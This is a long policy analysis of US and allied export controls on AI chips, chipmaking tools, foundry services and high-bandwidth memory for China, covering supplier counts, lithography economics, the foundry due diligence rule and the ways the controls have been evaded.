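China has at least ten AI chip designers. The ChinaTalk newsletter's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates their sales, though some of the figures run only to mid-2025. Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the total computing power. Alibaba's T-Head comes next, with about 470,000 chips, followed by Baidu's Kunlunxin (200,000), Cambricon (170,000) and Hygon (160,000). Enflame, Iluvatar, Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren each sold between 12,000 and 80,000.

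If the buyer needs powerful chips, step 1 cuts the list of ten Chinese suppliers to one or a few. The US threshold of 4,800 TPP is about 0.3 of an H100-equivalent. Dividing ChinaTalk's estimate of each firm's computing power by the number of chips it sold gives 0.15 H100-equivalents per chip for T-Head, 0.13 for Kunlunxin and 0.26 for Cambricon. Only Huawei's chips exceed the threshold on average, at about 0.34 for the Ascend 910B and 0.77 for the 910C. These are averages across several models, so a firm's newest chip may do considerably better.

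The number of capable suppliers shrinks further when volume is considered. Broadcom, the American company that turns Google's designs into finished chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Together they matched the computing power of 2 million H100s, more than twice ChinaTalk's total of 904,000 for sales by all ten Chinese designers over several years.

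Many firms design AI chips because a new designer doesn't have to build a factory. Google decides its chip's overall architecture, and Broadcom does the physical design and then orders the chips from TSMC, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia and AMD also depend on TSMC. Samsung and Intel are the only other foundries that can compete at the most advanced nodes, according to Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026* (2026). In early 2026 neither could match TSMC's volume and yield, according to Tom's Hardware. A dozen competing chip brands can therefore depend on a single manufacturer.

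Several smaller chip designers are based outside the United States and China, including Rebellions and FuriosaAI in South Korea, Preferred Networks in Japan, NextSilicon in Israel, and Graphcore, a British firm owned by Japan's SoftBank. They matter for export controls if any of them could supply a customer that the United States bars from buying Nvidia chips.

Rebellions is a good test because so much of its supply chain is in South Korea. Samsung manufactures its Rebel chip there on a 4 nm process and also supplies the HBM. The chip's specified TPP is close to that of the H100, so its performance is sufficient. Whether Rebellions can supply enough chips depends on the size of the order. A company that wants a few thousand could plausibly get them, so Rebellions counts as a capable supplier for that buyer. A company that wants several hundred thousand would be limited by Samsung's foundry.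 Tom's Hardware reports that Samsung's yields on its most advanced processes are not good enough for very large orders.

South Korea's government can license Rebellions' exports, but the company's chips also depend on inputs from other countries. Samsung's 4 nm process needs EUV machines from the Netherlands, deposition and etching machines from the United States and Japan, and photoresist from Japanese companies. Rebellions' engineers need design software from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens. Rebellions therefore fails step 4. The United States could stop a sale to China without cutting off any of these inputs, because its foreign direct product rule already covers the sale.

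Moving production to TSMC would add Taiwan's government to the governments involved without removing any of the others. SMIC would be willing to make chips for China, but its best process is less advanced, and it also uses foreign machines.

If the controlling states withheld inputs, some cutoffs would take effect sooner than others. The main software vendors now sell mostly time-limited licences, and a customer who stops paying loses access entirely, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. A foundry uses up photoresist continuously and would soon run short. An etching machine, though, keeps working until it needs a part the owner can't replace. A supplier with a factory full of foreign machines may therefore be independent for a year or two, long enough to fill a large order.

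### Where market shares and nationality mislead

Market share measures what customers bought, which can differ greatly from what a firm can make. Samsung and SMIC had similar shares of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, at 5.9% and 5.4%, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). But Samsung makes 2 nm-class chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*, while SMIC's best mass-production process has only about half the transistor density of TSMC's N3P. Intel also makes 2 nm-class chips, mostly for itself, and is not among TrendForce's ten largest foundries.

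The number of memory suppliers also depends on which kind of memory is counted. China's CXMT had 10% of the world market for DRAM, the ordinary memory that goes into HBM stacks, in the second quarter of 2026. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron had the whole HBM market, according to Counterpoint Research.

Counting suppliers by market share can also miss capable ones. Nikon's recent share of the immersion market is zero, yet it has made immersion machines for years and plans to deliver a prototype of a new model by 2027. An analyst who counted only current sales would leave out the one firm outside the Netherlands with a proven product. CSET warns against using its own market-share figures to judge what a company can do, because they lag behind innovation. The figures also leave out tools that a conglomerate builds only for its own factories.

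A domestic industry's share of world sales can also understate its importance to its home market. If China bought 40% of the world's dry etching machines and Chinese toolmakers sold only at home, their 11% of world sales would cover more than a quarter of China's purchases. CSET's data don't record where each sale took place, so they can't show how close this example is to the truth.

Assigning firms to countries causes a different kind of mistake. The Emerging Technology Observatory assigns each firm to the country where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. It therefore counts Mattson Technology, which is in the United States, as Chinese because a Beijing company bought it in 2016. Mattson is the largest supplier of dry stripping tools, which remove leftover photoresist, and accounts for much of China's 35% share of that market. The US government can require a licence for anything Mattson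 ships from the United States, so it can directly control a good part of this "Chinese" supply.

Siemens EDA is the reverse case. Its parent is German, but Siemens entered the business in 2017 by buying an American company, Mentor Graphics. Lin put the American share of chip-design software at 96%, and TrendForce put Siemens's share at 13% in 2024, so Lin presumably counted Siemens EDA as American. For export controls, where the parent is based matters less than where the programmers work and whose technology they use.

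Some suppliers are adding production outside their home countries. American toolmakers have been expanding in Southeast Asia, and Lam Research is building significant capacity in Malaysia, according to the news site KrASIA. BIS has to rely on its rules for foreign-made goods to control machines shipped from a Malaysian factory to China, because they are not exports from the United States. Japan's photoresist makers are also moving closer to their customers. JSR has built a plant in South Korea and plans to open one in Taiwan as early as 2028, and its two main Japanese rivals already produce in Taiwan. Japanese officials can stop shipments from Japan, but they would probably need help from the Taiwanese or South Korean government to stop shipments from plants there.

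A sole supplier may rely on parts from several countries. ASML assembles its EUV machines in the Netherlands, but the mirrors come from Carl Zeiss in Germany, and the light source comes from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013. Trumpf, another German company, makes the laser that drives the light source. The table lists one firm and one country for EUV, but the German and US governments could also stop production by blocking exports of these parts.

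This makes an EUV control easier to maintain, since any one of the three governments can block a sale. It also makes ASML harder to copy. A Chinese competitor has to find or develop its own mirrors, lasers and light sources, and learn to assemble them into a machine that works reliably in a factory. When the United States put the Chinese lithography company SMEE on the Entity List in December 2022, CSIS expected SMEE to struggle mainly because it would have less access to such foreign components.

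## Controlling chipmaking tools

Chipmaking tools fit the checklist better than chips, memory or software. Few companies make advanced tools, and newcomers take a long time to catch up. ASML spent €6 billion and 17 years on research and development before it could sell EUV machines at scale, according to IAPS.

The machines are also hard to hide. An EUV machine is the size of a bus and has more than 100,000 parts, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*, while a traveller can carry AI chips in a suitcase. ASML makes only about 130 immersion DUV machines a year, few enough to track.

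Buyers depend on the maker after delivery. *The Lithography Loophole* (Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres, American Enterprise Institute, 2026) reports that immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and that ASML's engineers often do it on site in China. Only chip factories have a use for these machines, so the makers know who their customers are.

Tools are harder to specify clearly. An immersion machine that prints 28 nm chips for cars can also print 7 nm chips for AI, with more work. A government that wants to allow the first use and stop the second has to distinguish between two buyers of the same machine. EUV machines avoid this problem because factories use them only for advanced chips. None has gone to China since the Dutch government blocked sales in 2019. Most of the leaks have involved older machines.

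### What a factory loses without EUV

The narrowest lines that a lithography machine can print side by side in one exposure have a width of about

k × λ ÷ NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k depends on the factory's process and cannot fall below 0.25. Immersion DUV has a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35. With k at 0.3, it prints lines about 43 nanometres wide. A standard EUV machine, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33, gets down to about 12.

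To print finer lines with a DUV machine, a factory splits a dense pattern into several sparse ones. It prints and etches the first set of lines, coats the wafer again, and prints the second set in the gaps. Two rounds can bring the width down to about 21 nanometres, and four to about 11, if each round lines up almost perfectly with the last. Another method needs less alignment. The factory prints one set of lines, deposits a thin film on their sides and removes the original lines, which leaves two thin lines in place of each thick one. This produces only parallel lines, so the factory has to cut them to shape with further exposures. Both methods require extra deposition, etching and inspection, so a factory without EUV needs more tools for those steps.

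Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres say that a modern 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and that a factory without EUV must double or quadruple about a dozen of them. If a chip has exactly 80 patterned layers, 12 of them critical, a factory with EUV needs 80 exposures. A factory that uses four DUV exposures for each critical layer needs 68 + 48 = 116, or 45% more. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that, in total, a factory without EUV needs one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer.

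The 36 extra exposures also create more chances to ruin a chip. If each one spoils 1% of the dies, a process that would have yielded 60% yields 42%. At 2%, it yields 29%.

According to estimates cited by Fedasiuk and Torres, SMIC's 5 nm process is even worse, costing 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20%. The table shows the resulting cost per die, assuming that the cost estimate is per wafer and that the die is the same size as those in Huawei's Ascend 910C. The $16,000 wafer and 60% yield in the first column are also assumptions.

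| | With EUV | With immersion DUV only |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one processed wafer | $16,000 | $23,200 |
| Dies of 665 square millimetres per wafer | 80 | 80 |
| Yield | 60% | 20% |
| Working dies | 48 | 16 |
| Cost per working die | $333 | $1,450 |

Each working die costs more than four times as much. For an AI chip with two dies, that adds about $2,200, which a buyer with no alternative may well pay, especially with state support. The loss of output is harder to accept, because each wafer yields only a third as many working dies. SMIC's chips also have only about half the transistor density of those made on TSMC's N3P process, so on these figures an SMIC wafer carries about a sixth as many working transistors.

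Multipatterning has no sharp physical limit. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a 2025 staff report from the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says that ASML's best immersion machines can be used for 5 nm chips and in some cases 3 nm ones, though probably at reduced yields. The limit on density is therefore mostly economic. Each increase in density requires more exposures and lowers the yield, until it costs less to use more dies of the older kind, even though they take more electricity and packaging.

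The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how many machines China needs for AI. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese companies bought close to 90 immersion machines in 2024, and that one machine could in theory make 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year. They report that Huawei aims to make 1.6 million logic dies in 2026. At 16 working dies per wafer, that takes 100,000 wafers and 11.6 million passes, which about five machines could do running nonstop, or ten at half that rate. China has several hundred. Although those machines also make the country's other chips, lithography capacity clearly doesn't limit Huawei's output at this scale, and a ban on new machines would do little to reduce it.

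They would matter more if China tried to match American volumes. The House Select Committee on the CCP expected US companies to deploy over 14 million AI chips at home in 2025. If each had two dies of the same size, Chinese factories would need about 170 machines running at half rate to make that many, plus all the other equipment and memory.

### Control by machine, by plant or by country

Governments can restrict sales of a tool throughout China, restrict what particular plants there may buy, or stop nearly all tool sales to the country. The United States does the first two. Its country-wide controls cover more than three dozen types of tool that factories need only for advanced chips. Many other tools are used on both old and new production lines, and the United States mostly restricts those only when the buyer is a plant that makes advanced chips or is on the Entity List.

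A control on the machine is the easiest to apply, because the exporter only has to read the specifications. But buyers then order machines that fall just below the limit. Researchers at the American Enterprise Institute want to base the limits on what a machine can produce, using measurable properties such as aperture, wavelength and overlay (how accurately the machine aligns one layer with the next). This would cover the immersion machines that buyers describe as equipment for older chips.

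The case for control by plant is that it leaves most trade alone. Toolmakers can still sell to factories that make chips for cars and appliances, and they can spend the revenue on research. But officials must know what happens inside each plant, and IAPS points out that American inspectors need permission from the Chinese authorities to look.

Shared ownership also weakens the controls. One state-owned investment company in Shenzhen owns three chipmakers, PXW, SwaySure and PST, as well as the toolmaker SiCarrier. The United States added PXW to its Entity List in December 2022 but did not add SwaySure and PST until December 2024. In those two years, toolmakers could sell to SwaySure and PST without the licence that a listing would have required. Staff of the House Select Committee on the CCP suspect that Lam Research made such sales. In 2024 Lam's sales to Chinese companies already under restriction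 fell by about $900 million, while its sales to the larger group that the United States had restricted by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. The committee did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law.

Both the committee and the American Enterprise Institute paper favour country-wide controls, because a machine can move between plants once it is in China. The committee would also cover every tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the size used for all advanced chips and many older ones. Its staff argue that Chinese toolmakers can currently replace foreign machines one type at a time, in busy factories that otherwise run on imported equipment, and learn from those factories' engineers. They say a full ban would force toolmakers to replace everything at once, with fewer growing factories to learn from.

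That would be expensive for the sellers. China provided 44% of Tokyo Electron's revenue in 2024, 42% of Lam's, 41% of KLA's, and 36% each of ASML's and Applied Materials', according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025). The committee replies that the factories would be built elsewhere to meet world demand for chips, and quotes ASML's former chief executive, Peter Wennink, who expected a "temporary hiccup" but little change to the company's outlook for 2030. This is plausible for advanced chips, which other countries want to make, but less so for older ones, because fear of Chinese overcapacity has made foreign companies wary of building factories for them.

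A ban on all 300-millimetre tools would cover many types of machine that Chinese companies already make. The committee partly allows for this by proposing licences where a Chinese company produces a comparable tool in substantial quantity, in effect a foreign availability test. Country-wide control is much easier to justify for immersion lithography, because China still has no proven substitute and the same machine can make both kinds of chip.

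### Parts and servicing

Toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other companies. ASML told investors that it would effectively have to stop business if it lost its supply of optics from Carl Zeiss for long. Chinese toolmakers depend on outside suppliers too, so the House Select Committee on the CCP recommends restricting important components.

Components do worse on the checklist than whole machines because they are smaller and more numerous, and some have other industrial uses. Fedasiuk and Torres would control complete machines first and add vital components later, arguing that assembling a lithography machine from smuggled parts is far slower than buying one.

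Parts can also improve machines that China already has. Chinese factories have fitted older ASML machines with better wafer stages, optical elements and sensors, with help from independent engineers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, which draws on the Financial Times. In *ASML under fire for selling DUV equipment to Chinese firm*, Martindale quotes Judith Huismans, a China specialist at RAND Europe, who said that the Dutch government had no export control on parts like those in dispute there and suggested that it consider introducing one.

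A ban on servicing, unlike a ban on sales, would affect the several hundred immersion machines already in China. US citizens and companies already need a licence to service equipment at advanced Chinese plants. But the foreign direct product rule does not explicitly cover work done after a sale, according to Domino Theory's *Dutch Aim to Create Strategic Autonomy With Chip Gear Export Controls*, and ASML has kept servicing its machines there. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would ban such servicing at the main Chinese chipmakers. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Dutch government rejected the proposal in November 2026.

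Without ASML's servicing, the machines would probably fail gradually, though how quickly is uncertain. If a fifth of the remaining machines failed each year, about half would still be running after three years. Chinese factories could also keep their best machines running with parts from the rest. At the volumes worked out above, they could maintain AI chip production for a long time by letting other production fall.

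Withdrawing the engineers would also remove some of the few outsiders who regularly see these machines and can notice when one has moved or a factory has modified it. The committee itself would let BIS license servicing where this helps protect the integrity of a controlled machine. As a compromise, ASML could service only machines whose location and use it can confirm. Chinese factories would then have a reason to keep machines where they declared them, but the arrangement would depend on ASML's engineers reporting on their own customers.

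### How the tools got through

China's chipmakers saw the controls coming and bought early. They spent $38 billion with the five largest toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. The change was sharpest in lithography:

| Share of ASML's machines sold to China, by number | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
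| Dry lithography (older machines without the water film) | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

The allies' delay made this easier. Washington published its broad controls in October 2022. The Dutch government restricted ASML's three most advanced immersion models in late 2023 and, according to the American Enterprise Institute, extended its controls in September 2024. Chinese buyers therefore had almost two years' warning.

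Part of the surge was later purchases brought forward. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and another Dutch toolmaker, ASM, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" everything they had bought, according to Gregory Allen's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (CSIS, 2024). China's share of ASML's system sales has dropped from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 and about 20% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). The 70% figure for 2024 is therefore a poor guide to normal demand, but China still has the machines it bought.

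Chinese buyers also switched to older machines. After the Dutch restrictions, Chinese orders for ASML's 2050i and 2100i models fell to zero, and orders for the slightly older NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The 1980i can make 7 nm chips, but the rules mainly kept it from a few advanced plants, so other plants could buy it, ostensibly to make older chips. The Foundation for American Innovation (2025), a Washington think tank, told Congress that Chinese companies then stockpiled these machines or diverted them to advanced production lines. The committee's staff are more cautious about diversion, writing that plants "could be" doing this.

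Chinese companies could also buy tools by using differences between national lists of restricted buyers. BIS's foreign direct product rule for tools exempts 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, whose own controls do not fully copy the American restrictions on individual buyers. The three big US toolmakers cut their sales to Chinese companies under US restrictions by 56% between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million. In 2024 Tokyo Electron sold such companies $1.23 billion of equipment, and ASML sold them $2.98 billion.

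These figures overstate how much the allies undid American policy. The committee counts a company as restricted if it appears on any of three US lists, and two of those do not limit exports. ASML also sells lithography machines that no American company makes, so its sales did not simply replace American ones. BIS was also approving many exports. When it put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020, it kept case-by-case review for all but the most advanced equipment. Between 2021 and 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates. BIS approved 110 and denied 22. The rest were pending or returned without a decision.

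American companies have also shipped more from factories abroad. According to CSIS, the three largest US toolmakers' equipment sales to China were about 1.1 times the value of US exports of such equipment to China in 2016, and 3.1 times in 2024. Industry sources told Allen that much of the early shift was a legal way around rules that covered only shipments from the United States. CSET also found older reasons, such as foreign acquisitions and wanting to be near customers in East Asia. In December 2024 BIS extended its rules to many tools made in places such as Malaysia, Israel and South Korea, which closed part of this route.

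Until October 2022, American companies could generally sell critical subcomponents and expert advice to Chinese toolmakers legally. By the time the US government stopped them, those toolmakers had received years of foreign help.

### Do the controls speed up China's own toolmakers?

Critics argue that the controls create the competitors they are meant to hold back. Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich argue in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that American restrictions have "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to replace US tools. They say Chinese factories no longer trust US suppliers and "design out" their machines in favour of Chinese, Japanese or European ones, so the US companies lose revenue, spend less on research and eventually lose their lead. Two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, paid for the study. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to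 China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, similarly told reporters in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology.

Allen disputes the cause in a study for CSIS, the think tank that also published the paper by Reinsch and colleagues. China set out to make its own chips and chipmaking tools long before the controls. A 2006 plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology, and an official 2015 roadmap set targets for domestic immersion DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. China also came to dominate equipment for making solar cells, whose export the United States never restricted, so open trade would not necessarily have protected American toolmakers.

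Allen then checked the companies' accounts for signs that Chinese factories were abandoning American tools, such as weak US sales in China. The three largest US toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is partly an estimate). Research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers rose very quickly both before and after the controls, though slightly more slowly after 2021.

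Neither test is conclusive. A factory that plans to drop an American supplier may first buy several years' worth of its machines, so stockpiling could hide a loss of trust for some time. The research figures leave out Huawei's tool subsidiaries, which may be among the biggest spenders. Allen acknowledges both problems. The study also contains some of the best evidence for the other side. In 2019 the Chinese memory maker YMTC had more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, working to remove American technology from its supply chain. No significant US control applied to YMTC at the time, but the US government had just shown its willingness to cut off a Chinese firm in the case of the telecoms company ZTE.

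Later figures support the critics more than Allen's did. Tom's Hardware, citing the Chinese chip industry's trade association, reports that domestic companies supplied 35% of the equipment that Chinese factories bought in 2025, compared with roughly 10% in 2022. The rise followed the broad controls of October 2022, but it also coincided with a spending boom and heavy state pressure to buy Chinese equipment. Nobody can observe how much of that pressure would have existed without the controls.

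The controls both help and hurt Chinese toolmakers. They bring in customers who can no longer buy foreign machines, but they also cut off foreign parts and expertise. The added customers probably matter more where Chinese companies were already close to a usable product, as in etching for older chips, and the lost parts and expertise matter more in lithography, where they were far behind. Domestic shares in 2025 fit this pattern: over 40% in etching and deposition, 25% in measurement and inspection, and 18% in lithography. However, lithography is also harder to learn, which could explain the pattern on its own.

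Reinsch and colleagues want the United States to limit further unilateral controls and offer its allies incentives to join joint ones. Allen agrees that partial controls are a bad tradeoff, because they give China nearly as much reason to replace foreign tools as full controls would, while denying it relatively little. They disagree about whether the United States should act when its allies won't. This question doesn't arise for EUV tools, because the only maker's government already blocks their sale to China. Reinsch and colleagues' warning against unilateral controls is strongest for etching and deposition tools, where Japanese companies can take over American sales.

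### What Chinese toolmakers can do now

Since the end of 2025, Chinese chip factories adding capacity have had to buy at least half their equipment from domestic toolmakers, which guarantees those toolmakers a market. NAURA passed KLA in 2025 to become the world's fifth-largest maker of chip equipment by sales. But Tom's Hardware reports that in March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of NAURA, YMTC and the design-software company Empyrean jointly called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

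Lithography is the weakest part of China's toolmaking, but it has advanced quickly since 2025. That year, SMIC began testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a company with links to Huawei. The Financial Times compared the machine to a 2008 ASML model. Potkin reports in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that Aishengna, the Shanghai company now producing immersion machines, has since absorbed Yuliangsheng's engineers. Aishengna is due to send its first machines to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT for testing in 2026.

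The machine reportedly prints 28 nm-class features in one exposure and could reach 7 nm with multipatterning. Its speed and overlay (how accurately it aligns layers) also matter, but nobody has published them. ASML's current flagship immersion machines process 330 wafers an hour and align layers to within 2.5 nm. A less accurate machine might make ordinary 28 nm chips but ruin most chips that need four aligned exposures per layer.

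Aishengna plans to build about 20 machines in 2027, less than a sixth of ASML's usual yearly output. But about ten machines running at half of ASML's theoretical rate could print the dies Huawei wants for 2026, so 20 slower ones could support a sizeable AI chip programme if they were accurate enough and Japan kept supplying the parts.

China is further from making its own EUV machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that generated EUV light but had not made any chips. Former ASML engineers, working under false names, built it with parts from older ASML machines, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025). The government wants it to produce working chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) gives 2030 as the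 earliest date for commercial use and warns that Beijing has overstated such breakthroughs before. CNAS considers China's access to older lithography machines the more serious threat.

Chinese EUV light sources are still much weaker than ASML's production sources, which deliver about 600 watts. A team at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached around 100 watts. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt source that it described as 90% Chinese-made and that is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). Because a wafer needs a certain dose of light, a machine with that source would take 40 times as long as ASML's to expose each one, other things being equal. The machine would also need mirrors, wafer stages and a light-sensitive coating good enough to use the light, and factories would have to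 learn to run the machine reliably. If a Chinese machine does make its first working chips in 2030, the EUV control will have lasted 11 years.

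## Controlling chip fabrication and memory

Controls on tools limit what Chinese factories can make, but a Chinese designer can also order chips from a foreign foundry that already owns the best machines. The United States must therefore control foundry services too. Dozens of companies can design an AI chip, but outside China only three foundries can make a leading one, and only three companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. The Bureau of Industry and Security made foundries report on their customers because a few foundries can help check the much larger number of designers and packaging companies they work with.

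A foundry doesn't necessarily know what it is making, though, or for whom.

### How Huawei got its dies from TSMC

Since 2020, US rules have required a licence to make chips for Huawei with American technology. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, says Huawei still obtained more than 2.9 million dies for its Ascend AI chips from TSMC. Huawei ordered the dies through front companies. Epoch AI reports that in 2024 Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo, which Epoch describes as a shell company.

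Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so 2.9 million dies would make 1.45 million chips, or about 1.1 million H100-equivalents before any packaging losses. That is more computing power than Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire output in 2026.

The law already prohibited these sales, but TSMC did not identify the real customer. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, foundries relied heavily on what designers told them and had trouble detecting customers who understated a chip's performance. A contract may forbid the foundry from analysing the customer's design file, and even an engineer who studies it may struggle to work out how fast the chip will run.

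In October 2023, BIS told foundries to treat a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM as a warning sign. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the control limits. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and pay another company to package it into a more powerful product.

### The foundry due diligence rule

BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule that puts the burden of proof on the seller. It starts from a presumption. If a foundry or packaging company wants to ship a logic chip made on a 16 nm-class process or a finer one, it must treat the chip as a restricted data-centre AI chip, and get whatever licence such a chip would need for that destination. Most of these chips are nothing of the kind, because phones and cars use the same processes. The rule therefore gives the seller three ways to overcome the presumption,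 which ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* sets out:

- **A trusted designer.** BIS has approved the designer, or the designer qualifies as "authorised", and it states in a datasheet or similar document that the chip is below the control limits.
- **The foundry's own packaging.** The foundry packages the chip outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and certifies that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
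- **An approved packaging company.** A company on a BIS list packages the chip and certifies the same thing.

If the package contains no HBM, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

BIS chose these measures because the manufacturers can check them. A foundry knows which process it used and can confirm the transistor count with the packaging company, so neither has to rely on the designer's claims about the chip's speed. The count also applies to the whole package, so a designer can't avoid the limit by ordering four dies of 25 billion transistors each and having them joined later.

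The limit of 30 billion transistors is a crude way to identify AI chips. At the maximum density of TSMC's N3P process, that many transistors fit on about 134 square millimetres, roughly the size of the main chip in a Huawei phone. Real chips are less dense, but as processes improve, more chips unrelated to AI will reach the limit.

The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Google's parent Alphabet, but also Boeing and Sony. BIS looks at a company's compliance record, its ownership and its ability to prevent diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China cannot apply, because BIS thinks they could come under pressure to give foundries false information.

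Authorised designer status is a stopgap for companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not yet vetted and that come from Taiwan or certain partner countries. The foundry has to complete a questionnaire about each designer, covering matters such as whether it is overpaying or has named a freight company as the final destination. Every quarter the foundry also tells BIS which restricted or presumed-restricted chips it sold to the designer, and how many. From April 2026 only companies that had applied for full approval were to keep this status, and only for 180 days after applying. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (BIS, 2026) moved the April date to 31 December 2026 to give companies time to apply and BIS time to process the applications.

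### What BIS narrowed in November 2026

Designers that BIS had never examined could use the two packaging routes. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in a South Korean trade newspaper, reports that the main users were smaller companies without approved status. But a Chinese investor could also set up a company in Southeast Asia, split a design into chips below the transistor limit, and have a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them.

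Since 19 November 2026, designers have been unable to use either packaging route if they are located, or their ultimate parent is headquartered, in a country of concern or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The table shows how this affects four kinds of designer whose chips are below the control limits.

| Designer | From January 2025 | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia or another approved company | Provides a datasheet | Provides a datasheet |
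| Taiwanese start-up without approval | Provides a datasheet, and the foundry reports to BIS | The same, but it must apply for approval by 31 December |
| Singaporean start-up without approval | The foundry or an approved packaging company certifies the transistor count | Needs BIS approval or a licence |
| Company with a Chinese parent | The same certification | Needs a licence |

The last row covers far more than AI chips. Chinese-owned designers cannot gain approved status, so they now need American permission for nearly any chip a foreign foundry makes for them at 16 nm or finer.

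The foundries reacted within days. TSMC told staff to halt affected orders, according to The Business Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Samsung also told Chinese customers it would hold back some chips until it had licences. Samsung's customers include Baidu's chip business, Kunlun, and TikTok's parent, ByteDance. Nobody has confirmed how many chips are involved. An industry source told the Financial Times that Washington would probably license ordinary phone chips, but that waiting for the licences could seriously disrupt production.

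The disruption could affect Huawei indirectly. Patel and colleagues noted in 2025 that phone makers such as Xiaomi and Oppo had their chips made at TSMC, which left SMIC more capacity for AI chips. They also believed that Huawei was still getting data-centre CPUs and networking chips from TSMC through front companies. If the new rule sends these orders to SMIC, they will compete with Huawei's Ascend AI chips for SMIC's machines.

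That would reduce Huawei's AI output only if SMIC were short of capacity. In 2026 memory appears to be the scarcer input.

### How memory became the tighter limit

BIS announced its controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. Chinese buyers had expected the controls for months. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung supplied China with 11.4 million HBM stacks directly, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million.

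An Ascend 910C needs eight of these HBM stacks, so China had enough for about 1.6 million chips. That single month's shipments would supply roughly 875,000, more than Huawei's whole output in 2025. Samsung had a strong reason to sell because it had failed to get its HBM into the leading Western AI chips. With only three companies making HBM in volume, one company's decision to clear its stock was enough to delay the control's effect by more than a year.

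Some HBM reached China after the deadline too. Patel and colleagues report that two distributors shipped non-functional chips with HBM attached. They believe this route closed in 2025 after they exposed it, but that others may exist.

Huawei has had fewer problems with processor dies. Besides the TSMC stockpile, it can use dies made by SMIC. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm or finer in 2026, or 720,000 a year. They called this estimate conservative, and it excludes the factories Huawei is building for itself. Even if SMIC got only 16 working dies from each wafer, the pessimistic figure used earlier for a factory without EUV, making 1.5 million two-die chips would take about 190,000 wafers, or about a quarter of its advanced capacity.

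China's memory industry started much further behind. CXMT, its largest memory maker, could process about 250,000 wafers of ordinary DRAM a month in 2025. Turning DRAM into HBM also requires etching vertical holes through the dies, filling them with metal, thinning the wafers and stacking the dies precisely. CXMT had not installed the tools to convert its lines. Patel and colleagues expected it to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000–300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They noted that Chinese negotiators had asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but had not asked for access to TSMC or lithography machines.

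The controls may not keep CXMT out of HBM for long. CXMT can still buy tools from Japanese companies to make the vertical connections, and it can replace restricted stacking machines with older, slower ones at little extra cost. Chinese packaging companies such as JCET are also building stacking capacity, so CXMT could pass the work to them if a control targeted it alone.

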